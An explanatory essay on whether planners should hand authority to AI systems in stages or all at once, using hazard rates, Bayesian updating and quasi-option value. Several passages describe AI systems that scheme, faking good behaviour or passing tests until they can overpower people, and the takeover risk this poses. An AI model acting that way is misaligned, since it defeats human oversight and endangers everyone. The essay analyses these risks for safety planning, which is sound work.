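# Staged delegation to AI: when what is learned justifies a longer period of risk

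## The choice between a staged and a one-time transfer of authority to AI

Staged delegation is the transfer of authority to AI systems in steps, with a decision after each step to continue, hold or withdraw. The alternative is a one-time transfer, in which people give AI systems full authority in a single planned step. Both are among the plans for surviving what writers on AI safety call the acute risk period, or risk period, when advanced AI makes catastrophe unusually likely and nothing yet prevents it. Possible catastrophes include an irreversible loss of human control over AI, an engineered pandemic and a great-power war. Under these plans, the period ends when AI systems that people have reason to trust take over removing the remaining dangers.

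The planners might be the leaders of an AI company, a government or a coalition of governments. A staged transfer lets them find out whether the AI systems deserve authority before handing over all of it. A one-time transfer ends the period of risk sooner if it goes well.

### What the AI systems would take over

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt calls a full transfer of authority to AI "deference". The AI systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable successors and aligning them, which means making them pursue the goals people intend. They would manage outside risks: misaligned systems from other developers, foreign adversaries, terrorists who misuse AI, a collapse in people's ability to tell what is true, and some dangers unrelated to AI. They would also make the strategic decisions, such as when to build something more capable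 and how much effort to spend on safety first.

People might agree to defer to AI because the alternatives get worse as AI improves. Greenblatt argues that past some level of capability, developers can no longer contain a system that works against them, and human labour becomes too slow to compete. The proposal is to defer to systems only a little above the minimum capability for the job, roughly that of top human experts. Weaker systems are less likely to be schemers, which fake good behaviour while pursuing their own goals. Even these weaker systems might run more than 30 times as fast as people.

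The first systems would not have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for a "basin of good deference", in which each generation of AI is aligned and wise enough to make the next one more so. Given a good start and a lead of perhaps a month over the outside dangers, Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that the systems manage the risks at above 90 percent. But a good start is hard to get, and Greenblatt's essay describes deferring in a rush as hugely risky and prefers buying more time.

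AI would have authority to handle an emergency, while humans would still decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth. The goals in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* are similarly modest: to end the acute risk period, prevent coups, and protect public deliberation from superhuman persuasion. The AI systems might then return decision-making to people.

Planners who decide against a transfer need a fallback. The simplest is to keep human control and continue working. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes some stranger options. A careful developer could stop, let rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety research. Or it could try to emulate human brains on computers so that human minds could work at machine speed. The roadmap very tentatively estimates that this would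 take a massive effort three to five years, even with help from powerful AI. The quality of the fallback matters a great deal because planners will have to rely on it if a stage ends in a decision against transfer.

### Trust and decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of transfer of authority. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to overpower or ruin them, and rely on the systems not to do it. In a decision handoff, people let AI systems make the decisions, either outright or in practice, as when a human official signs whatever the AI recommends. Either kind can be small or large.

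| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Trust handoff | A programmer lets an AI write most of a program, although it could plant security holes that the programmer would never notice. | Thousands of copies of one AI run across a company's data centres, help to secure the company's own network, and design and align their successor. |
| Decision handoff | The programmer stops choosing how to organise the files and accepts any suggestion that is not plainly absurd. | A superintelligent AI negotiates a treaty with another country's AI. The human committee above it approves, because its past objections always ended with the committee changing its mind. |

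The large examples come from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. To explain why formal power does not determine who makes the decisions, Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

One of the two handoffs can happen without the other. For example, a charity's board may fully trust a candidate for chief executive never to lie to it or refuse to be fired, but still not want to hire them because they would make different decisions about risk. Conversely, AI systems could make all the important decisions while being unable to seize power even if they tried, but this would need extremely good safeguards, and Kokotajlo finds it hard to picture.

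The order of the stages matters. Kokotajlo expects companies to hand over trust too early and decisions too late, and warns of a "worst of both worlds" period in between, when AI systems could take over if they wanted to but people would still be slowly making the decisions that could reduce the other dangers. A badly designed sequence of stages would create such a period. It would also defeat the purpose of staging, because planners can count on withdrawing authority only while the AI cannot yet stop them.

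One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that "trust handoff" is a vague concept. A company's employees could destroy it if they all chose to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have "handed off trust". The reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well the checks and balances work, and whether power is held by one AI or many competing ones. The point is fair, and Kokotajlo grants that both handoffs are matters of degree. A description of a stage therefore needs to specify which systems get which powers and who could still stop them.

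### How danger adds up over time

To compare a quick transfer with a slow one, planners have to add up danger across months. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The economist Li Gan works through a simple case: Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

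1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. The answer falls short of 12 percent because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for April's hazard to act on. In general a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The probability that builds up while a stage lasts is the exposure of that stage. Three months at 1 percent a month make an exposure of about 3 percent; three months at 10 percent a month make one of about 26 percent.

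Some dangers do not grow with time. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the distinction between state hazards, which come with being in a certain state, and step hazards, which come with a transition to a new state. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to explain the difference. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because the state hazard lasts as long as the planet has no defences. The size of a step hazard does not in general depend on how long the transition takes.

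Gan applies the distinction between state and step hazards to AI development. Using a model of a given capability is a state hazard, which accumulates every month. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step hazard, which accumulates with each unit of capability gained. Slowing development therefore adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard. During a pause, there is no step hazard, but the state hazard continues.

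The same accounting applies to a transfer of authority. Outside risk is largely a state hazard, which accumulates every month as rivals keep training models and thieves keep trying to steal them. The handover is a step hazard. If the AI is secretly hostile, the danger arrives when it becomes able to overpower people, and it makes little difference whether planners took two weeks or two years to reach that point.

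### The argument that staging prolongs danger

Put together, these pieces yield a simple argument against stages.

1. Until the risk period ends, outside risks impose some hazard every month.
2. Only a completed transfer to AI ends the risk period.
3. Stages postpone the completion of the transfer.
4. The danger of the transfer itself is a step hazard, and dividing the step does not shrink it.
5. Therefore stages add exposure and take none away.

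Suppose that outside risks are 1 percent a month and that there is a 20 percent chance that the AI would use full authority catastrophically. An immediate transfer then carries a 20 percent risk. If planners spread the transfer over a year and learn nothing, the world has an 89 percent chance of getting through the year and then an 80 percent chance of surviving the full transfer. The chance of surviving both is 71 percent, so the total risk rises from 20 to 29 percent.

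The first three premises have respectable economics behind them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development can lower the total risk of catastrophe, partly because it shortens the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology. Their result concerns acceleration across all sectors of an economy, and they allow for exceptions when policy fails badly enough, so it gives the argument only a mechanism. Bostrom also argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the choice is between different risky paths, because the path without superintelligence has its own continuing dangers, along with 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes.

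The second premise is too strong. An AI with authority over one narrow job, such as defence against engineered viruses, might lower the outside hazard long before the transfer is complete. Redwood Research expects that deferring to AI on some tasks, while humans keep control of others, will be important well before full deference. If early stages do useful work, going slowly does less harm than the argument implies.

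### The reply that stages teach

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. This particular AI either would abuse full authority or would not, and the 20 percent in the example reflects the planners' uncertainty about which is true, unlike the one-in-six chance of a die roll. If they learn more from a stage, they can refuse to take the step in just those cases where it would have gone wrong.

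Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes a staged transfer. AI systems would first have to make good decisions where little is at stake, for example in running a company. People would then go through a period of making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. The evidence to look for includes consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where the AI could misbehave. Bentham's Bulldog strongly supports handing over most major decisions, so a preference for stages need not come from reluctance to transfer authority.

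Planners can use Bayesian updating to calculate how much the result of a stage should change their confidence in an AI. They multiply the prior odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose they think the AI is 80 percent likely to be trustworthy, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a trustworthy AI passes a certain stage 95 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one passes 40 percent of the time, which is the stage's false-pass rate. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which brings them to 9.5 to 1. The planners' confidence rises to about 90 percent, which roughly halves the risk of empowering an untrustworthy AI. A failure would lower their confidence to 25 percent, and they would turn to the fallback.

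If the false-pass rate is also 95 percent, the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the stage provides no evidence. This could happen because a scheming AI has a strong reason to behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending.

Extra time can be used to improve the AI as well as to find out how good it is. In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a year of safety research at the ordinary pace reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That figure comes from assumptions fitted to a scenario, not from measurement. The model implies that without safety learning, delay can only add exposure to state hazards.

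Both sides can accept all of this and still disagree, because the dispute is about how much planners learn per unit of exposure. If the AI passes a three-month stage with the 40 percent false-pass rate, the chance of empowering the wrong AI falls by roughly half. At an outside hazard of 1 percent a month, the stage carries a 3 percent risk, which many people would accept. At 10 percent a month, the risk is 26 percent, more than the original danger of the transfer.

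### Three options at any date

Planners can wait, run a limited stage or transfer full authority to AI at any time. Firms face a closely similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models their choice between waiting, piloting and full deployment, and finds that greater uncertainty can raise the value of waiting and of a pilot at the same time. In the paper, the value of a pilot also depends on what it produces that remains useful when the next AI model arrives, such as tests and skills. A firm can usually recover from a bad choice, but the world may not recover from transferring authority to a hostile AI.

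Waiting leaves the world exposed to outside risks, and planners can learn only from research and from tests that give the AI no real authority. A limited stage adds the risk of harm from the powers the AI has been given, but it also provides evidence of how the AI uses them. A full transfer incurs the whole step hazard at once. It ends the outside risks soonest if the AI is trustworthy, but if the AI is not, anything planners learn afterwards will probably come too late to use.

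Authority may also drift to AI without anyone choosing to transfer it. The AI Futures Project's roadmap describes this as riskier than a planned handoff. Even then, Bentham's Bulldog expects some distinct decisions along the way, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system. The three options arise again at each decision.

Choosing well among them means solving several problems in order. Planners first need to know the value of keeping the choice open, which economists call quasi-option value. They then have to design a first stage that teaches them something and that they can still withdraw. Because the stage will take months, they must estimate the expected harm from an extra month in the risk period. They must also judge how much a pass would show about an AI that has reasons to pretend. They can then calculate whether what they would learn justifies the added risk. A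 developer with rivals close behind also has to divide a limited lead between testing the AI and leaving it time to act. Finally, planners must choose which observations should speed up, hold or halt the transfer, and write the rule down before the evidence arrives so that nobody is tempted to explain away a result.

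## Valuing a choice that is kept open

In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out how to value postponing a decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers in 1974 asking when a society should develop wilderness that it can never restore. Government agencies seemed to make such decisions without allowing for what they might learn later, as Graham-Tomasi (1993) recalls in *Quasi-Option Value*. Arrow and Fisher showed that ignoring later learning favours development too much. They called the missing amount quasi-option value, which is the expected gain from being able to use later information because nobody has yet taken the irreversible step.

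The benefits of developing land, such as timber or crops, are usually easier to estimate than the benefits of leaving it alone. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) describes a wild relative of corn that botanists found in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico where development was due to begin. The plant is a perennial, whereas farmers have to sow ordinary corn every year. By a very rough estimate, a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year. If the land had been developed before the botanists found the plant, nobody would have known what was lost.

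### Two periods and a tract of land

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) consider planners deciding whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent, but if the planners leave the land wild now, they decide again in a second period.

Let B₁(1) be the first-period benefit of developing now and B₁(0) the first-period benefit of not developing. Planners know both. The second-period benefits are B₂(1, θ) if the land is developed by then and B₂(0, θ) if it is still wild, where θ stands for whatever planners do not know today, such as whether a valuable plant grows there. They will learn θ through research between the two periods, whether or not they develop this tract.

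With E for an average weighted by probability, the planners' prospects have these values:

- Develop now: V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Wait, learn θ, then choose: V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- Wait, then choose without learning θ: V⋆(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The expressions for waiting differ only in the order of E and max. Planners who learn θ pick the better use of the land in each possible world, and the average comes afterwards. Planners who do not learn it have to average first and then pick one use for every world. Quasi-option value is the difference:

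QOV = V̂(0) − V⋆(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Both terms assume that planners do not develop now, so quasi-option value measures what the information is worth to planners who have kept the choice open.

Learning θ can never make planners' average result worse, because they are free to ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The value of the information is therefore never negative. Fisher (1997) uses the general form of this argument, Jensen's inequality, in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, and it applies here because taking a maximum is a convex operation.

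The argument does not require planners to dislike risk, which is why the value is called "quasi-option value". Option value, an older idea that Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, depends on risk aversion, and economists now agree that it can be positive or negative. Planners who do dislike risk can measure the benefits in utility instead of money, and the derivation stays the same.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to the Mexican corn, using partly real and partly invented numbers. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring any future benefit and a 90 percent chance that developing it would. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Even though development had the higher expected benefits, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, and immediate development made sense only if its first-period benefits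 exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

### The calculation for a transfer of authority

The same method applies if full transfer to AI takes the place of development. Suppose the transfer is worth +100 if the AI is trustworthy, which has a probability of 0.7, and −150 if it is not. Refusing to transfer is worth 0. Transferring now is then worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−150) = 25.

If planners could first find out for certain whether the AI is trustworthy, they would transfer in the good case and refuse in the bad one:

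0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

The quasi-option value is 70 − 25 = 45. If waiting for the answer reduces value by the same amount whatever the answer is, planners should wait as long as that amount is below 45. Most of the loss would probably come from outside risk.

If the probability of a trustworthy AI is instead 0.95, transferring now is worth 87.5 and learning first is worth 95, so the quasi-option value falls to 7.5. A delay that reduces the value of learning first by 10 is no longer worthwhile, because waiting would then be worth only 85. Planners should transfer at once, even though waiting would remove a 5 percent chance of disaster.

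| Probability that the AI is trustworthy | Transfer now | Best choice without the answer | Learn first, at no cost | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −75 | Refuse: 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 0 | Either: 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.70 | 25 | Transfer: 25 | 70 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 87.5 | Transfer: 87.5 | 95 | 7.5 |

The quasi-option value is highest at a probability of 0.6, where planners without the answer would be indifferent between transferring and refusing. It falls on both sides as one choice becomes more clearly right. When planners lean towards transfer, it is the expected loss they would avoid by learning first, here 0.3 × 150. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, similarly describes it as the average loss over the cases in which planners would reverse the decision if they could. When planners lean towards refusal, the value is the expected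 gain they would otherwise miss.

A worse catastrophe justifies a longer delay only up to a point. If the probability of the good case is 0.7, raising the loss from 150 to 200 raises the quasi-option value from 45 to 60. But once the loss passes about 233, uninformed planners would refuse the transfer, so the answer could only let them go ahead in the good case. That is worth 70, however large the loss is.

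The value of learning first also depends on the fallback. If refusing the transfer were worth −60 instead of 0, because planners would then face the outside risks without the AI's help, learning first would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = 52, and the quasi-option value would be only 27. People with a poor fallback gain less from discovering that an AI is untrustworthy because refusing the transfer also leaves them badly off.

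All these figures assume that the test gives a perfect answer, and a test that some untrustworthy AIs can pass is worth less. The numbers would also be hard to agree on. For decisions about land, Fisher and Hanemann suggest asking the decision-maker directly. For a transfer, the question would be roughly "If you had not yet committed yourself, how much would you give up to know the answer before you had to choose?"

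### Uncertainty, irreversibility and learning

Quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning. If any of them is missing, this reason to wait disappears.

Further study has no value if planners already know that the AI is trustworthy, because transferring is worth 100 either way. It can also have no value when they are uncertain. Suppose they are unsure how competent the AI is, and a transfer would be worth 100 with a very competent system and 40 with a mediocre one. They would transfer in both cases, so learning which system they have would have no value for this decision. More generally, according to Graham-Tomasi, quasi-option value is zero unless some of the possible news would lead planners to act and some would lead them to hold back. A company that intends to go ahead whatever its tests show therefore gains nothing by waiting for the results.

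Irreversibility matters because information is useless to people who can no longer act on it. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) follow Hanemann in writing the option value as the value of the information to planners who have waited minus its value to planners who have acted. In the transfer example this is 45 − 0. If planners could take back authority without loss, the information would also be worth 45 to them after a transfer, and they would have no reason to wait for it.

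Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that an untrustworthy AI would do damage worth 20 before planners noticed and removed it. Transferring now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, compared with 70 for learning first, so planners should accept a delay only if it reduces the expected value by less than 6. The ability to withdraw authority is so valuable in an early stage because it prevents most of the loss that waiting would otherwise prevent. But if planners wrongly believe that they can withdraw authority, they will value an immediate transfer at 64 when it is worth 25.

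If planners cannot learn anything by waiting, they face the same gamble later, and the transfer is then worth 25 minus whatever is lost through the delay. They would need another reason to wait, such as safety research that makes the AI itself more trustworthy.

Arrow and Fisher assume that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accept in *Quasi-Option Value* that the case for some action becomes stronger when planners can learn only by acting, and they give exploratory oil wells as an example.

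### The value of information and the value of postponing

The value of information is how much better the best decision does, on average, with the information than without it. Quasi-option value differs slightly because it assumes that planners wait in both cases. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann found that the two are distinct but that the value of information is a bound on quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information, and sometimes larger.

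The gap appears when waiting has a cost. The table gives the transfer example with a delay cost of 10.

| | Probability 0.70 | Probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer now | 25 | 87.5 |
| Wait, then choose without the answer | 15 | 77.5 |
| Wait, then choose with the answer | 60 | 85 |
| Quasi-option value | 45 | 7.5 |
| Value of information | 35 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.95, planners should transfer now even if they expect to learn the answer later. That prospect does not improve their best decision, so the value of information is 0. The quasi-option value is still 7.5 because it is calculated for planners who wait, whether or not waiting is wise. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not a sufficient reason to delay. The economist A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann attribute this error to confusing quasi-option value with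 the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative and here is 85 − 87.5 = −2.5.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), a draft finance paper, disputes Hanemann's floor with the example of a project that would lose money today but that investors expect to be profitable later. The floor holds under Hanemann's definitions, and the objection seems to come from a change of baseline. The draft compares informed investors with people who must invest now or never, whereas Hanemann compares them with people who may also postpone without learning anything.

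The now-or-never baseline comes from another theory of waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats a chance to invest as similar to a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Their option value is the worth of being free to invest now or later, with learning, minus the worth of having to invest now or never. It therefore includes the effects of postponement itself, as well as the value of what investors learn.

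A standard example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

- Investing now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600.
- Committing today to invest next year, without learning the price, is worth (2,200 − 1,600)/1.1 ≈ $545.
- Waiting to see the price, and investing only if it rises, is worth 0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600)/1.1 ≈ $773.

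The quasi-option value is the gain from seeing the price for someone who would wait in any case. It is $773 − $545, or about $227 using unrounded figures. The Dixit-Pindyck value is $773 − $600 = $173. It is about $55 lower because it also counts the loss from postponing a profitable investment by a year.

Fisher had claimed that the Dixit-Pindyck option value was equivalent to the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry value, also called quasi-option value. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2003), Mensink and Requate showed that the Dixit-Pindyck value also includes the value of postponing without regard to uncertainty. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt partly supported Fisher's claim. They found that the two values are equal if investors would wait even without new information and both theories assign the same value to waiting.

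Planners can decide on a transfer more directly with the Dixit-Pindyck value, because they should wait if it is positive. With a loss of 10 from delay, it is 35 at a probability of 0.7 and 0 at 0.95. Quasi-option value has the advantage of separating what planners would learn from what they would lose by delaying. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, recommends it when people want to understand this trade-off as well as make the decision.

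Traeger also warns against comparing quasi-option value with the whole expected value of acting now. It should be compared with the loss from delay, because planners who wait can still transfer later. At a probability of 0.95, for example, a transfer now is worth 87.5 and the quasi-option value is 7.5. If the loss from delay is 5, waiting is worth 90 (87.5 plus 7.5 minus 5) and is the better choice.

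### Counting the value only once

Quasi-option value corrects an analysis that leaves out learning. It is not an additional benefit of waiting, like the scenery of a wild valley or the safety research done during a pause. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that a well-constructed decision analysis produces this value as an output, and that an analyst should not enter it as a separate item.

A decision tree, a diagram that lays out each choice and each possible piece of news in order, usually already includes the value of learning. Suppose a delay reduces the value of the outcome by 60 and the probability that the AI is trustworthy is 0.7. On the waiting branch, the decision to transfer or refuse is made after learning whether the AI is trustworthy, and the branch is worth 70 − 60 = 10. Transferring now is worth 25, so it is the better choice. An analyst who then adds 45 for "option value"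 raises the waiting branch to 55 and wrongly reverses the decision, because the 70 already includes that 45.

The addition would be correct in a simpler analysis that used only averages. Waiting would then be valued as a later transfer worth 25 − 60 = −35, and adding 45 would bring it to 10, the same as in the tree. One can also subtract the 45 from the value of transferring now, and some economists describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice. Graham-Tomasi proposes calling this version a quasi-option tax, since the two ideas give different numbers once planners can choose how much to develop. Either adjustment belongs only in an analysis that leaves out learning.

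### When better information favours commitment

Larry Epstein found that people who expect better information should keep their choices more open in some problems but not in others. His paper *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) compares decisions that start from the same beliefs but differ in how much the decision-maker will learn before the next choice.

If the choice is all or nothing and acting now is irreversible, better information can only weaken the case for acting now, as the natural view holds. It raises the value of waiting and does nothing for people who have already acted. The result also holds when planners choose how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more they expect to learn, the less they should pave at first.

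It can fail when people choose how much to consume and how much to save, or when a firm chooses how much capital to install. Epstein's condition concerns the benefit of doing a little more of something today. That benefit depends on what people will believe after the news arrives, and better information spreads their possible later beliefs further apart. If the wider spread lowers the average benefit, they should do less today, and if it raises the average benefit, they should do more. If the effect differs from one set of beliefs to another, the direction has to be worked out for the particular case. Mathematically, the average benefit falls if the slope of the value function is concave in the later probabilities and rises if it is convex.

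The firm installs machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after it learns the price. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, report that for a common type of production function, the best number of machines depends on how easily labour can replace them, relative to the returns from operating on a larger scale. If replacement is easy, a firm that expects to learn the price should install fewer machines than one that does not. If it is hard, the firm should install more, because extra workers would be of little use without extra machines if the price turned out to be high.

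Preparations for a transfer could work in the same way. Suppose the AI has an even chance of being trustworthy, and a transfer is possible only if planners first spend 20 on secure data centres that they cannot resell. Without better information, a transfer is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so planners would refuse it and should not build the data centres. If they will learn the truth before the transfer, building is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, so they should build. Expecting better information leads them to make an irreversible investment, because they could not act on good news without the data centres.

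Economists disagree about how often such exceptions matter. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied goods that may prove harmful and found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, meaning their tendency to set more aside when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. This condition is fairly restrictive. Narain and colleagues reply that conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary, so the preference for flexibility can hold even when they fail. They consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. They also separate flexibility from irreversibility, which helps in cases like the data centres, where nobody can get the money back but building leaves planners with more choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives a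 simpler test. The preference for flexibility holds if information becomes more valuable as people become more flexible.

A one-time transfer is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, so the prospect of better evidence can only count against making it today. With a staged transfer, planners also choose the size of the first stage. They might hand over a tenth or half of the AI's eventual authority, and build more or less of what a later transfer would need. Some of these commitments would narrow their later choices and others would widen them, so planners who expect to learn a great deal cannot conclude that the smallest first stage is best.

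## Designing a first stage that teaches and can be withdrawn

Arrow and Fisher's planners learn about the land while they leave it alone. People deciding whether to transfer authority to AI can learn some things the same way, such as from research on how AI systems work internally. But they also want to know how an AI behaves when it has real authority, and they may only be able to learn that by giving it some. A first stage therefore has to give the AI enough authority to produce evidence, but not so much that people can't take it back.

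### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

Learning is passive if the information arrives whatever planners do, and active if they have to act to get it. Active learning can reverse the advice to wait. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and A. M. Freeman (1984) considered natural areas whose future value people can discover only by developing part of them. Planners who leave such an area untouched keep their choice open but learn nothing that would help them make it, so they do better to develop at least a small part now. In the 1987 version of their paper on the subject, Fisher and Hanemann found that quasi-option value stays positive under different assumptions about learning. When learning is active, however, planners have to take a small step to obtain that value.

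According to Fisher and Hanemann, the practical importance of this result depends on whether acting is the only way to get the information, and on how much action it takes. They doubt that most decisions about wild land require learning by acting, because biologists can study a plant's medicinal uses without anyone clearing the forest. With AI, whether acting is necessary probably depends on the question. Developers can test in a simulation whether a system is competent to defend a computer network, but it is harder to find out whether it would misuse control of a real network unless they give it that control.

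Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, reveals everything. The best choice is then to develop either a sliver or the whole area. The earlier transfer example shows how much depends on this assumption. The AI is trustworthy with probability 0.7, and a full transfer is worth 100 if it is and −150 if it is not. Let s be the share of full authority that the AI receives in the first stage, and r(s) the chance that the stage reveals the truth. If the stage exposes an untrustworthy AI, planners withdraw and lose 150s. If it reveals nothing, they go on to the full transfer and lose 150. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the plan is worth

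25 + 45 × r(s) × (1 − s),

where 25 is the value of transferring at once and 45 is the quasi-option value. A bigger stage is more likely to reveal the truth, but it also does more damage if the AI is untrustworthy.

| Chance that the stage reveals the truth | Best share of authority | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, however small the stage | As small as possible | Almost 70 |
| Square root of s | One third | 42.3 |
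| Equal to s | One half | 36.3 |
| Zero below a share of 0.6, certain from there on | 0.6 | 43 |

These figures assume that planners can withdraw at any share. Suppose instead they can withdraw only while the AI has at most 30 percent of full authority. If the chance of learning the truth equals s, they should give it the full 30 percent, and the plan is worth 34.5. But if evidence appears only at 60 percent or more, they would learn nothing from any stage they can withdraw. An AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending would create this situation.

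Planners can usually combine active and passive learning. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, model a case in which information may arrive by itself, but developing more land makes its arrival more likely. When planners lose little by waiting, being able to test leads them to develop some land they would otherwise have left alone. When they lose a lot by waiting, it often leads them to develop less, because without a test they would have developed everything at once. Planners with rivals close behind also lose a lot by waiting, and a limited stage may keep them from a hasty one-time transfer. Attanasi and Montesano also found that a test is more valuable when information is more likely to arrive from elsewhere, so planners need not treat safety research and a limited stage as substitutes.

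### What a pilot costs and what it builds

The firm in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* has to choose among its three options. It knows how capable today's AI is but not how capable next year's will be. Its surplus from using AI depends on the AI's capability multiplied by the firm's own skill, such as knowing which tasks to automate and how to check the output.

- **Deploy:** The firm pays a large cost that it cannot recover and starts earning at once. It learns from real use, but its installed system captures only a fraction of next year's improvement in AI.
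- **Wait:** The firm pays nothing and gains no skill. Next year it sees the new AI and deploys it if that would be profitable.
- **Pilot:** The firm pays a small cost and earns nothing from operations, but its skill grows. Next year it has the same choice as a firm that waited, with more skill to use.

Let k be the firm's present skill, ℓ the skill that a pilot adds, M next year's AI capability, A the scale of the surplus, I the cost of deployment, p the cost of the pilot and δ the discount on next year's money. Then

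- Wait = δ E[max{AkM − I, 0}]
- Pilot = −p + δ E[max{A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0}]

A pilot beats waiting if the added skill raises the expected value of next year's choice by more than p. To be the best choice overall, it must also beat immediate deployment. The paper gives these values for a case in which the firm expects AI capability to rise from 1 to 1.8:

| | System captures 20% of the improvement | System captures 80% of the improvement |
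|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −0.098 | 0.358 |
| Pilot | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Wait | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The pilot costs 0.12 in both columns. In the 20 percent case, the pilot remains the best choice until its cost reaches about 0.22. In the 80 percent case, the firm should deploy immediately, because it can do so without missing much of the later progress. The author, Gaurav Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so they are not estimates for real companies.

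A stage in transferring authority to an AI is harder to plan than a firm's pilot. The firm can lose at most the cost of the pilot, and the model assumes the firm knows in advance how much skill it will gain. Planners of a transfer know neither their largest possible loss nor how much they will learn. An AI that stands to gain authority may also behave differently during a trial, which the firm's AI has no reason to do. Rivals appear in the model only as a fixed cost of delay, although a real rival might respond to the pilot.

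A stage may lower outside risk while it runs, which is an advantage over the firm's pilot, which earns nothing. As in a firm, some of what the stage builds would remain useful after developers replace the AI, including trained staff, monitoring tools and a tested way of withdrawing authority. But evidence that the old system was trustworthy might not apply to its successor.

### How fast to take the next step

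After a first stage begins, planners have to decide how soon to extend it. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, study a similar choice about a new technology that is either good or bad. In their model, nobody can undo adoption, and everyone who has adopted keeps producing public evidence, so everyone learns faster as more people adopt.

More adoption today produces better information for later decisions, while waiting lets the next adopters use evidence already on its way. A planner who wants the best total result weighs these two effects. When confidence in the technology is low but not hopeless, the planner should approve more adoption than the current odds alone would justify, because many later decisions can benefit from the evidence. When confidence is high, the planner should approve less, because few remaining decisions could use extra evidence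 and existing adopters already supply a good deal of it.

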